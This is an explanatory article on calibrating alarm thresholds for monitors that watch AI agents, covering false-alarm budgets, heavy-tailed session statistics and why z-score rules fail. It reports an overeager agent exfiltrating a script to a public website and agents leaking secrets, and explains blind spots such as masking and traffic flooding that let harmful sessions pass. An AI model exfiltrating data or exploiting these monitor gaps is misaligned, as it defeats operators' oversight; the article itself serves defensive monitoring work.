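# Setting alarm thresholds for rare AI agent actions when normal behaviour is heavy-tailed

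## What does an alarm threshold do, and how many false alarms can it allow?

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to other software, that carries out a task by taking one action after another. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might read files, edit code, run the tests and look something up on the web. Each request the model sends to other software is a tool call. A session is the whole run of work, from the first instruction to the last reply. *TraceLab* (2026) reports 432,510 tool calls across 4,265 coding-agent sessions, an average of about 100 per session, but the number varies enormously from one session to another.

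Nearly all of this activity is harmless, but some is not, so operators often run a monitor alongside the agent, a second program that checks what the agent does. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by Anthropic about its coding agent, describes an agent that tried to share a script for debugging by posting it to GitHub Gist, a website for snippets of text. The monitor's rules block such a command as data exfiltration, which means moving internal data outside, because the user may consider the script confidential. Anthropic attributes such incidents mostly to overeager agents, though the same check would stop an agent that an attacker had hijacked. The monitor now runs by default on most of Anthropic's plans, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* lists actions aimed outside the user's environment among the monitor's targets.

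Suppose a company wants to catch the same behaviour across all its coding agents. For each session, its monitor computes a score, X, by adding up the data the agent has sent to outside addresses, with more weight given to unfamiliar addresses. A higher score means a more suspicious session. The company also picks an alarm threshold, τ. The monitor raises an alarm when X exceeds τ, and nobody looks at sessions that score below it. Other monitors use language models as judges to score each action in turn. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on statistical tests for agents, describes this approach and points out that such scores carry no guarantee about how often a decision based on them will be wrong. Any guarantee has to come from how the operator sets the threshold.

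Two numbers describe how well a threshold works, and people often confuse them. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alarm, and its target value is α. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. When harmful sessions are rare, even a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% can have a precision below 1%.

How low α needs to be depends on what happens after an alarm. In Claude Code, a mistaken block usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another route. A false alarm sent to a person does more harm. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) notes that someone has to investigate each false alarm before dismissing it, and that repeated false warnings make people slower to respond to the next one. The alarm budget is the number of alarms the reviewers can handle each day, and dividing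 it by the number of sessions a day gives α.

Harmless sessions make a threshold hard to set because some of them can send unusually large amounts of data. Most coding agent sessions might send a few kilobytes, while an occasional legitimate one uploads a whole dataset. A distribution has a heavy tail when its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, so very large harmless values keep occurring as monitoring continues. Adult heights, by contrast, follow a bell curve, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average. The threshold has to be above almost all harmless values but below the harmful ones.

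### The base-rate arithmetic

If a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one of them is harmful, a monitor that detects 80% of harmful sessions raises an average of 0.8 real alarms a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also raises about 100 false alarms a day from the 9,999 harmless sessions, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

In general, if π is the share of sessions that are harmful and d is the share of those that the monitor detects,

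precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α).

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.8 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 89% |

In the first row, cutting the false-alarm rate improves precision far more than raising d does. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, raising d from 80% to 100% increases precision only from 0.8% to 1%. Keeping d at 80% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% increases precision to 44%.

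*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive vastly outnumber the sick. Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of its alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, the operator gets 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson chose these volumes as reasonable assumptions and did not measure them, but the conclusion holds even if they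 change a lot, because the false-alarm rate must be roughly as low as the rate of the events being detected.

There is less evidence on what precision people will tolerate. For the journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he turned to studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and ships. He read them as showing that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. By that standard, even the 44% precision in the table is poor. Still, one false alarm a day is few enough for a reviewer to check each one, which is a reason to consider the number of false alarms as well as the ratio.

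Recent work repeats the calculation for detectors with very good headline results. In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) built a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with junk traffic. On one benchmark it missed 0.08% of attack samples at a false-alarm target of 1%. If one sample in a thousand were an attack, 14% of its alerts would be real attacks, and at 340 decisions a second it would raise about 7,400 false alerts an hour. Lowering the target to 0.1% cut this to 313 an hour and barely changed the share of missed attacks. False alerts can fall this much with so little change in missed attacks only where harmful scores lie far above nearly all the harmless ones.

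Nobody knows π for AI agents with any confidence, which makes precision hard to predict but hardly affects the count of false alarms. When harm is rare, almost every session is harmless, so the daily count is close to α times the number of sessions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) accordingly sets α by review capacity rather than by a precision target. It warns that precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in deployment, because benchmarks contain far more harmful cases than real traffic does. It takes its fixed audit budget from Greenblatt and colleagues, who allowed human review of 2% of agent runs, which would be 200 reviews a day at 10,000 sessions a day.

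A false-alarm rate can also be converted into a number of false alarms per day. The industrial sensors in Blakely (2026), *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, produce a sample every 30 seconds, so a detector that decides on every sample makes 2,880 decisions a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% then means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. Blakely fixed the 0.1% target before seeing any results and left each control room to decide whether three a day is tolerable.

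### One session can offer many chances to alarm

These figures all assume that the rate and the count use the same alarm unit, which is whatever one alarm is counted against, such as a tool call, a session, a task or a day. In Axelsson's installation, a million records a day make up 100,000 events of ten records each. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore gives ten false alarms a day if it applies to records, but one a day if it applies to events.

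Agents make the problem worse because a monitor often scores every step. Suppose each harmless step has a probability p of triggering an alarm, independently of the others. One step stays silent with probability 1 − p, all n steps stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one alarm in the session is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates how false alarms accumulate over a session for monitors of language-model agents. If steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% per step gives a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm in five steps, 40.1% in ten and 64.2% in twenty. Steps in one session are rarely independent, and Gao also gives bounds that hold without that assumption. For n steps with a false-alarm rate of p per step, the chance is at least p and at most np (or 1, if np is larger). It equals p when the false alarms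 at every step fall in the same sessions, and np when no session has more than one.

Agents fall between those bounds. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a software deployment password. Before each model call, a small classifier used the second agent's internal activations to score how likely the call was to leak the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of calls in harmless control runs exceeded it. Runs in which the agent was pressed but never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls. If flags were independent, about 69% of runs that long would have at least one. The measured figure was 59%, because flags clustered in the same runs.

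That clustering lowers the rate per run by ten percentage points, but the monitor still interrupts most of the agents that did nothing wrong. If a flag only sends one call to a quick second check, a 5% false alarm rate per call may be acceptable. If it halts the agent, the rate per run matters more, and keeping that rate low means missing more leaks. The original threshold caught 82% of leaking calls. When Raghav raised it until only about one non-leaking run in twenty was flagged, the monitor caught 26% of the leaking runs by their first leak. He chose the stricter threshold using the test runs themselves to show the trade-off, so a threshold fixed beforehand could do worse.

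The more calls a session has, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. At 1 false alarm per 10,000 tool calls, a session of 100 calls has about a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the company in the table applied its target to each call instead of each session, it would have about 100 false alarms a day and a precision below 1%, as in the first row. The upper bound implies that holding each call's false alarm rate to α/n keeps the rate for a session of n calls at or below α. For a session of 100 calls and a target of 1 in 10,000, that is a rate of one in a million per call.

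This correction works poorly when sessions vary in length. At one in a million per call, a session of 1,000 calls has ten times the false-alarm risk of a session of 100, so the largest legitimate jobs are the most likely to trigger false alarms. The operator can avoid the conversion by giving each session a single score, such as its highest call score, and setting τ on those session scores. Gao uses this approach and declares the unit before setting any threshold, because more data about single steps does not reveal the rate for whole tasks.

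### Several detectors at once

False alarms multiply in the same way when several detectors watch one session. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) studied agents that spend money without a person confirming each payment. The payment sessions were artificial, generated from the statistics of real ones, and the checks covered features such as price, spending pattern and duplicate charges. Seven detectors, each with a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms, together sent 47% of cases to review. Seven independent detectors would have sent 52%, so the overlap between the actual detectors reduced reviews only slightly.

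To fix this, they combined the detectors into one score and fitted one threshold to it, using only clean training sessions. With a target false alarm rate of 10%, the combined system flagged 6.5% of clean test sessions, and two repeats with freshly generated data gave 7.6% and 7.2%. The rate stayed under the target partly because the scores take only a limited number of values, so the threshold has to jump from one value to the next.

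The detectors met their false-alarm target but still missed many attacks. The combined system caught 26% of attacks at a target of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. Eight of the twenty kinds of fraud in the benchmark were detected no better than chance. Overcharging, for example, was hard to detect because the upper tail of honest prices overlaps the range of fraudulent ones. Dishonest sellers charged 15% to 70% more than they had quoted, but 14.6% of honest purchases also exceeded the quote by more than 15%, and the largest was more than double it. At a target of 10%, the fitted tolerance was 45% above the quote, and the system flagged 3% of the overcharging sessions. According to Srivastava and Paul, doing better would mean refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate traffic.

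They also estimated the cost of alarms. The median payment in the real data was $0.007, so a human review at an assumed $1.00 costs 143 times the payment it examines, and running the system costs about seven times the value it protects. The system breaks even at a median payment of around $0.05, and cost is no longer an objection for agents that spend whole dollars. For the smallest payments, a person can at most review an agent after evidence against it has built up, so the alarm unit has to be larger.

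### Setting the threshold from the budget

An operator with thousands of detectors cannot tune each one by hand. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) shows how to set all the thresholds in advance, using only the volume of data and the alarm budget.

The method requires each detector to keep a probability model of normal behaviour. When an event arrives, the detector computes its p-value, which is the total probability the model gives to events that are no more likely than this one. A very unusual event therefore has a p-value near zero. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a threshold α. If events follow the model, the chance that a p-value raises an alarm is at most α, whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of alarms from N p-values is then at most αN, so an operator who can handle M alarms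 in the period that produces those p-values sets α = M/N.

The p-value puts all detectors on one scale. The raw scores from a detector that models network ports and one that models the balance of incoming and outgoing data are not comparable, but a p-value of 0.0002 means the same for both. The models can also keep learning while the threshold stays fixed. Average false-alarm counts add up even if the detectors tend to fire together, so the budget covers the whole fleet without correcting for overlap.

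Bridges and colleagues tried this on artificial network traffic with a simulated attack mixed in. They ran two detectors for each of 1,246 internal addresses, and these 2,492 detectors produced 1,565,596 scores in 337 minutes, or about 4,650 a minute. The target was one alert a minute, so they set α to 1 in 4,650, or 0.000215. The system raised 0.64 alerts a minute. A second version recomputed α every minute from the previous minute's traffic, so the operator did not need to know the volume beforehand. It raised 0.43 alerts a minute. They compared both versions with cut-offs that other researchers commonly use. A p-value of 0.003, which corresponds to three standard deviations on a bell curve, gave about 14 alerts a minute, and 0.02 gave about 50. Either cut-off could be reasonable for a single statistical test, but at 4,650 scores a minute both produce too many alerts for an operator to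 read.

The calculated threshold also missed more attack records. Only 0.4% triggered an alert, compared with 7.6% at the customary threshold of 0.003. The alarm unit matters here as well, because an analyst needs one good alert per attack, not one per record, so the drop is less serious than it looks. When the simulated attacker began scanning the network, even the self-adjusting version raised nearly 50 alerts at once. The budget limits the average number of alerts, not the number in any single minute, so a real surge of alerts still reaches the analyst.

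In the self-adjusting version, an attacker who floods the network with traffic raises the volume and so lowers α, and the attack can go undetected because the threshold is stricter. Bridges and colleagues suggest a separate detector that monitors only the volume.

Their second experiment matters more for agents because the method failed on real traffic. The traffic came from an office of about 50 researchers, and an existing detector summarised it every half minute and fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the summaries. Over 200 summaries, a p-value threshold of 0.01 should have produced two alerts, but it produced more than 60. Bridges and colleagues concluded that the real data had much thicker tails than the Gaussian. The detector's fitting procedure made the mismatch worse by discarding the most extreme 15% of the data before estimating what was normal.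 The M/N calculation was still correct, but the p-values used in it were wrong by a factor of thirty in the region where a low α puts the threshold. An operator can at least notice such a failure by comparing the number of alerts with the number the budget predicts.

### A worked example with a known answer

With real agents nobody knows the true distribution of harmless scores, which makes it hard to say whether a threshold is right. An invented case with a known distribution avoids the difficulty. Let the alarm unit be a session, and let the score of a harmless session exceed x with probability

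P(X > x) = x^(−3), for x of at least 1.

X could be, for example, the amount of data a session sends out, in multiples of the smallest amount any session sends. Half of all sessions score below 1.26, one in a thousand exceeds 10, and one in a million exceeds 100. In this heavy tail, making an event ten times rarer multiplies the score by about 2.15, so the score rises by more each time. Under an exponential distribution, it would rise by the same amount each time.

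The company has 10,000 harmless sessions on record, with independent scores, and expects 10,000 new sessions a day. Its reviewers can handle one false alarm a day, so the target false-alarm rate α is 1 in 10,000. The correct threshold solves τ^(−3) = 0.0001, which gives τ ≈ 21.5.

Setting τ too low or too high makes the alarm less useful. A threshold of 10, a little under half the correct value of 21.5, gives ten false alarms a day, so precision stays below 10% if there is one harmful session a day. A threshold of 4.6 gives 100 false alarms a day. A threshold of 46 gives only one every ten days, but it misses every harmful session that scores between 21.5 and 46.

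The company doesn't know any of this. It has only its 10,000 recorded scores, and on average just one of them is above 21.5. About 37% of records this size contain no score above 21.5. The highest recorded score can't make up for the missing information because it varies too much from one record to another. In 90% of records, it is between 15 and 58. A threshold of 15 would raise about three false alarms a day, while a threshold of 58 would raise about one every three weeks.

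## Is the normal behaviour of AI agents really heavy-tailed and bursty?

The tail in that example was invented. In 2026, several companies and universities published statistics on real agent traffic. These show that session sizes are very uneven and that agents work in bursts, but they give much less information about sessions as rare as 1 in 10,000, the level at which the company needs to set its threshold.

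### How uneven session sizes are

A quick way to judge unevenness is to divide the 99th percentile by the median. This ratio is 6.6 for an exponential distribution, whatever its average, so a much larger ratio suggests a heavier tail.

*TraceLab* covers the everyday work of 43 developers with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median session had 25 tool calls, a quarter of the average. One session in a hundred had more than 1,438, or 58 times the median. Costs were even more uneven, with a median of $0.61 per session and a 99th percentile of $178.

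Three larger studies use data from production systems. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a week of sessions from GitHub Copilot's coding agent. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) studies four Microsoft 365 services, including a research agent that answers a question through a long loop of searches and a chat service that works less independently. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the Chinese company Ant Group, examines two weeks of traffic on a platform for general-purpose agents.

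| Source | Sessions | Counted per session | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99th ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceLab* | 4,265 | tool calls | 25 | 176 | 1,438 | 58 |
| Liu and colleagues | 13.5 million | tool calls | 13 | 111 | – | – |
| Arya and colleagues, Deep Research | 691,293 | model calls | 13 | – | 160 | 12 |
| Same, Enterprise Assistant | 23,538 | model calls | 1 | 28 | – | – |
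| Same, Coding Agent | 8,157 | logged events | 14 | – | 963 | 69 |
| Same, Enterprise Chat | 13.2 million | model calls | 3 | – | 52 | 17 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 948,400 | model requests | 2 | 76 (95th) | 250 | 125 |

Every ratio in the last column is well above 6.6. The ratios are only roughly comparable, because the studies counted different things and a very small median inflates the ratio. Deep Research has the lowest ratio even though the application, not the user, starts 89% of its model calls. Perhaps its sessions are more alike because it does only one kind of job.

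A few sessions also account for most of the work. On the Ant Group platform, the largest 5% of sessions made 56% of all requests, compared with about 20% under an exponential distribution. *SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two computing clusters that serve a commercial coding agent. In both, the top quarter of sessions used more than 80% of the tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), rather than the roughly 60% expected under an exponential distribution. The logs cover only two hours, from 10:00 to 12:00 on 29 May 2026, so they cut off the longest sessions and probably understate the tail.

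Long sessions are a problem for any score summed over a session, such as the company's total of data sent outside. A session with 1,438 calls can reach a very high total even if none of the calls is unusual.

### Bursts and long pauses

Agents work in bursts largely because they wait for people. After each request, an agent makes calls a few seconds apart until it finishes, then waits for the next request. In Deep Research, the median gap between consecutive model calls was 8.4 seconds, but one gap in a hundred was longer than about 20 minutes and the longest lasted 7.9 days. If the gaps were exponentially distributed with the same median, only one in a hundred would exceed 56 seconds. Gaps before a new user request made up only 7% of all gaps but 93% of the idle time.

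Other logs also show bursts of activity separated by longer pauses. In *TraceLab*, the median time spent waiting for a person was 1.4 minutes and the 99th percentile was 13.9 hours. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 hours of logs from three deployed applications: a coding agent with 35,037 sessions, a search-based question-answering agent with 141,376 and a general assistant with 2,386. The median coding session was active for only 20% of its lifetime, and most of its pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. In the clusters that Wang and colleagues studied, about 90% of reuses of stored context came within roughly 100 seconds of the previous request that shared it. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) reports that 89% of the intervals within 3.97 million search sessions were under a minute, with occasional long delays.

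Automated work is steadier. About 36% of tasks on the Ant Group platform started automatically, and these were spread fairly evenly over the day. In chains of tasks, the 99th-percentile gap before the next task was 26 minutes when a user started it and 22 seconds when an agent did. A monitor that scores bursts may therefore need separate thresholds for supervised and scheduled agents.

Total traffic is also smoother than the traffic of one session, because many sessions overlap. During two peak hours in the two coding-agent clusters, even the quietest minute had more than 60% of the average number of requests. But over a whole week, Copilot traffic rose to four or five times its baseline during the day, and weekend sessions were fewer but longer. How bursty the data look therefore depends on the alarm unit. An alarm that counts calls per session must allow for long silences and sudden runs,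 while one that counts calls per day across all agents must mostly allow for daily and weekly cycles.

Some bursts come from how a platform keeps its records. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions from agents that run on GitHub's servers. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 new sessions were requests for code review, a type that hardly appears at any other time. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly logged these requests as agent sessions. A monitor calibrated on those two weeks would have been fitted to a pattern that soon disappeared.

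### A few tools take most of the calls

In *TraceLab*, Claude Code used 54 tools, but the three that run commands, read files and edit files made up more than 80% of its calls. Codex used 31 tools, and its top three made up 95%. On the Ant Group platform, 52% of tool calls ran commands, 29% searched or read, and 0.4% asked the user a question. A tool used at that last rate appears on average once in 250 calls, so most sessions never use it. Counts of rare actions are therefore mostly zeros, so they need their own statistical treatment.

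The mix of tool calls depends on how the task starts. Commands made up 49% of tool calls in tasks that users started and 82% in tasks that started automatically. If a company calibrates a monitor on supervised sessions and then applies it to scheduled ones, ordinary behaviour may look unusual.

The same unevenness appears in what agents look up. In one of the three applications that Chang and colleagues studied, agents fetched web pages 4,389 times in a day. About a quarter of the distinct addresses came up more than once, and these accounted for 64% of the fetches. The other 36% went to addresses that appeared only once. Visiting a new page is therefore normal for an agent, which is a problem for a score that gives extra weight to unfamiliar addresses. The score would probably work better if it treated each website as one address, because whole websites would repeat more often than individual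 pages.

### How to tell what kind of tail it is

A large ratio between the 99th percentile and the median is compatible with several kinds of distribution. Three are especially relevant to agents.

- In a power law, P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−a) for large x. The worked example had a = 3. The shape ξ, which peaks-over-threshold methods estimate, equals 1/a.
- In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of X follows a bell curve. Its tail is also heavy, but it eventually falls faster than any power law.
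- In a mixture, the data combine several groups, such as casual users and heavy users. The combined data can look heavy-tailed even if no single group has a heavy tail.

Mixtures are likely. Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot users into five types, whose average use ranged from 23,000 to 1.1 million tokens per turn. Faulty runs can form another group. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), one language model averaged 18 turns per task on a data-analysis benchmark when it reasoned before acting. Without that step, it averaged 109 turns, and its longest run took 786. Yuan and colleagues traced the long runs to repeated failed edits. Without the reasoning step, the model tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95% of those attempts failed.

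Three standard diagnostics help separate these cases. The simplest is a log-log survival plot, which shows the share of sessions larger than x against x on logarithmic axes. A power law gives a straight line with slope −a. A lognormal bends steadily downwards, and a mixture often has a bump or kink where one group gives way to another. Over a short range, though, a lognormal can look almost straight.

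The mean-excess plot takes a level u and shows by how much, on average, the values above u exceed it:

e(u) = average of (X − u) over all values with X > u.

For an exponential distribution, e(u) stays constant as u rises, while for a power law with a > 1 it rises in a straight line, e(u) = u/(a − 1). In the worked example, sessions that score above 10 exceed 10 by an average of 5, and those that score above 100 exceed 100 by an average of 50. For a lognormal, e(u) also rises, but more slowly. For a mixture of exponential groups, it rises at first and then levels off at the average of the group with the largest values. The right-hand end of the plot is unreliable because each point there depends on only a few sessions.

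The Hill estimate puts a number on the tail. Take the k largest values, divide each by the next largest value below them, and average the logarithms of the results:

ξ ≈ (1/k) × Σ ln(X_i / X_(k+1)), with the values in descending order and i running from 1 to k.

If the tail is a power law, the Hill estimate settles near 1/a over a range of k. If the tail is lognormal, the estimate keeps falling as k shrinks and only the most extreme values remain. The estimate is positive even for exponential data, so a single positive value does not prove that the tail is heavy. It is also imprecise in small samples. If sessions are independent, its standard error is about ξ/√k, which is 15% of ξ for the largest 1% of the sessions in *TraceLab*.

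### Why the type of tail matters at 1 in 10,000

The percentiles in *TraceLab* show how much depends on the choice of distribution. One session in ten had more than 176 tool calls, and one in a hundred had more than 1,438. All three kinds can pass exactly through those two points.

Under a power law, a session that is ten times rarer is about 8.2 times larger (1,438/176). Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes two such steps and gives about 96,000 calls. For the mixture, suppose that 14% of sessions are of a long type, with exponentially distributed sizes averaging 548 calls, and that the rest stay below 176. Each step then adds 1,262 calls instead of multiplying the size, which gives about 4,000 calls. The lognormal estimate falls between these two.

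| Distribution | Threshold for 1 in 20 | Threshold for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 556 calls | 4,000 calls |
| Lognormal | 365 calls | 24,000 calls |
| Power law | 331 calls | 96,000 calls |

At 1 in 20, the lognormal and the power law differ by only 10%. The mixture differs more, but the company does not need to choose a distribution at this level, because about 213 of the 4,265 sessions lie above the threshold and it can count them.

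At a target false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions, the largest threshold is 24 times the smallest, and a dataset of this size contains on average fewer than 0.5 sessions above the correct threshold. If the company set its threshold using the mixture when the power law was true, its 10,000 sessions a day would produce about 33 false alarms instead of one. If it used the power law when the mixture was true, sessions with fewer than 96,000 calls would almost never trigger an alarm, true or false.

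### Who has tested the tail

The production studies mostly describe their tails. *TraceLab* and Liu and colleagues call session sizes heavy-tailed based on percentiles and the share of work done by the longest sessions. Arya and colleagues also drew a log-log survival plot and built a simulator that generates session sizes from a mixture of lognormals. For session size, the simulated and measured cumulative shares never differed by more than 0.10. That is close enough for planning memory, but agreement within ten percentage points can't show whether the simulator is accurate in a tail that contains only 0.01% of sessions.

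*Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) formally compared distributions for another kind of agent behaviour, how unevenly agents return to the items in their memory. It fitted a truncated power law, which behaves like a power law up to a point and then falls off exponentially. A bootstrap test then checked whether the data departed from the fitted curve more than chance would explain. Two of three runs passed, and the third narrowly failed. All three favoured the truncated power law over a lognormal. The exponential cut-off matters for thresholds because it makes extremely large values much rarer than a pure power law would predict.

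The best-fitting distribution can also depend on the period studied. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined posts with at least 100 comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The number of comments per post fitted a pure power law during the launch phase, but a lognormal or a power law with a cut-off fitted better over the full period. If session sizes behave similarly, a company that chooses its distribution in a new agent's first weeks could set its alarm threshold far too high.

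### The logs seldom count risky actions

Most of these studies were done to plan computing capacity, so they counted tokens, calls and waiting times. They seldom counted actions that matter for safety monitoring, such as deletions, payments or changes to permissions. Tool names do little to identify these actions, because an agent can use the same command tool to list a folder or delete it. The public version of *TraceLab* leaves out the text of each command, and Liu and colleagues did not collect it. If the number of calls is heavy-tailed, any score summed over calls is likely to be heavy-tailed too, but we can infer little from this about how often harmless agents delete files.

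The studies also did not separate harmless sessions from harmful or broken ones. A session with thousands of calls might be a large legitimate job or an agent stuck in a loop, and only the legitimate job belongs in the calibration set. The 4,265 sessions in *TraceLab* come from only 43 people, so a few heavy users may account for much of the tail.

The public dataset from Richards and colleagues offers the best chance to fill the gap, because it keeps the full text of 28.5 million tool calls. About 64 of its 635,886 sessions would lie beyond a 1-in-10,000 threshold, enough to check the threshold directly. Nearly all the sessions come from a single agent working on public code in a fresh, isolated environment, so they could be used to measure how often such an agent deletes files but would be a poor guide to payments or to work on a company's internal systems.

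## Why does a z-score rule misfire on heavy-tailed behaviour?

The simplest way to turn past scores into a threshold needs only their mean and their standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean. A z-score is a value's distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations. A z-score rule raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a fixed number k, so

τ = mean + k × standard deviation.

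The usual choice is k = 3. On a bell curve, 0.135% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. Raising k to 3.72 reduces that share to 0.01%.

The rule comes from factories, where Walter Shewhart used it to decide when a production process had changed. *What are Control Charts?*, in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, describes setting limits at three standard deviations as accepted American practice, whether or not the data follow a bell curve. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) traces Shewhart's 1931 limits to a bound that holds for any stable process and lets up to about 11% of values fall outside. The limits were linked to the bell curve soon afterwards, and the much smaller error rate that people now quote comes from that link.

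### Three standard deviations on a heavy tail

In the worked example, where P(X > x) = x^(−3), harmless sessions have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866. With k = 3 the threshold is 4.1, and 1.45% of harmless sessions exceed it. At 10,000 sessions a day, the company expects 13 or 14 false alarms and gets 145.

| k | Threshold τ | False alarms a day if scores followed a bell curve | Actual false alarms a day |
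|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1,587 | 755 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 228 | 296 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 13.5 | 145 |
| 3.72 | 4.7 | 1 | 95 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 0.00001 | 33 |
| 23.1 | 21.5 | practically 0 | 1 |

The bell curve overstates the false alarms at k = 1 and is roughly right at k = 2. At higher k it predicts far too few to be useful, because its tail falls much faster than the real one. Getting down to one false alarm a day takes a k of about 23, which the company can't work out from the mean and standard deviation without already knowing the tail.

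Real data can need a multiplier just as large. Cirfeta (2026), in *Sensitivity Limits and Operational Threshold Calibration for DINOv2-based Gravitational-Wave Glitch Characterization*, studied 188,142 half-minute segments of data from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. A vision model compared each segment with a catalogue of known disturbances, so unusual segments had low similarity scores and the heavy tail was on the left. The lowest score was 41 standard deviations below the mean, which on a bell curve has a probability below 10^(−373). Cirfeta calculated that a false-alarm rate under 0.01% would need k ≈ 23.9, which is close to the 23.1 in the worked example only by coincidence. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives two incompatible counts of segments scoring below 0.95, 181 and about 9,400.

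Cirfeta then set the threshold from the recorded scores instead, for a false-alarm rate of 0.005%. The detector missed all 1,417 artificial disturbances that he added to the data. At a looser threshold of 2.5 standard deviations, it had caught two of the five kinds of disturbance when they were strong enough, but with no control over false alarms. He attributes the misses to the score, which averages over the whole segment and so barely changes when a disturbance is short, a problem that an accurate threshold can't fix.

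### One extreme value can hide others

The z-score rule can also fail by staying silent. A very large value raises the standard deviation, and so raises the threshold it has to pass. If a value counts towards its own mean and standard deviation, its z-score among n values can never exceed

(n − 1)/√n.

*How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) describes how this limit affects small samples. With ten values, no z-score can exceed 2.85, so a rule with k = 3 never fires, however extreme the value. That rule needs at least eleven values before it can fire, and a rule with the k of 23.1 required in the worked example needs more than 500.

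A z-score rule is even more likely to miss extreme values when there are several, because each one lowers the others' z-scores. Statisticians call this masking. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example with ten numbers, eight of them between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. The two outliers are obvious, but their z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, met the limit in practice. They had usage data from more than 45,000 groups of 14 disks in backup systems, and no disk had a z-score above 3.474. The team that supplied the data put this down to physical constraints. In fact 3.474 is simply 13/√14. If m of the n values are equally extreme, the limit drops to

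√((n − 1)(n − m)/(nm)),

which is 2.36 for two disks out of 14. A rule with k = 3 could therefore flag one failing disk but not two that were failing equally badly, and in these systems a third failure in a group loses data.

Large samples help, but extreme values can still go undetected. When n is large, the formula implies that equally extreme values all go undetected once they make up more than 1/(1 + k²) of the sample. That threshold is 10% for k = 3 and under 0.2% for k = 23.1. At k = 23.1, 19 equally extreme sessions in a record of 10,000 would mask one another completely.

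An operator can remove the hard limit by leaving the new session out of the baseline, but extreme sessions already in the baseline still raise the threshold. Suppose one agent in the company's record got stuck in a loop and scored 1,000, while the other 9,999 sessions were ordinary. That one session raises the standard deviation from 0.87 to about 10 and the three-standard-deviation threshold from 4.1 to about 32. False alarms fall from 145 a day to one every three days, but the company now misses any harmful session that scores below 32.

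### When the standard deviation never settles

The variance of a power law (the square of its standard deviation) is infinite when the exponent *a* is 2 or less. Agent data may well be in this range. If the tail of tool calls in *TraceLab* follows a power law through its 90th and 99th percentiles, *a* is about 1.1.

Any actual record has a finite standard deviation, but it depends mostly on the few largest values and keeps growing as the record gets longer. When a is below 2, it grows roughly as n^(1/a − 1/2). With a = 1.1, a record a hundred times as long typically has a standard deviation six or seven times as large. The threshold therefore rises even though the agents' behaviour hasn't changed, and both the false-alarm rate and the chance of catching anything fall towards zero. Real sessions have a maximum length, so the true variance is finite, but the standard deviation levels off only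 once the record is long enough to include sessions near that maximum.

The worked example has a = 3, so its variance is finite, but estimates of that variance are still erratic because their sampling error depends on the average fourth power of the values, which is infinite for any a up to 4.

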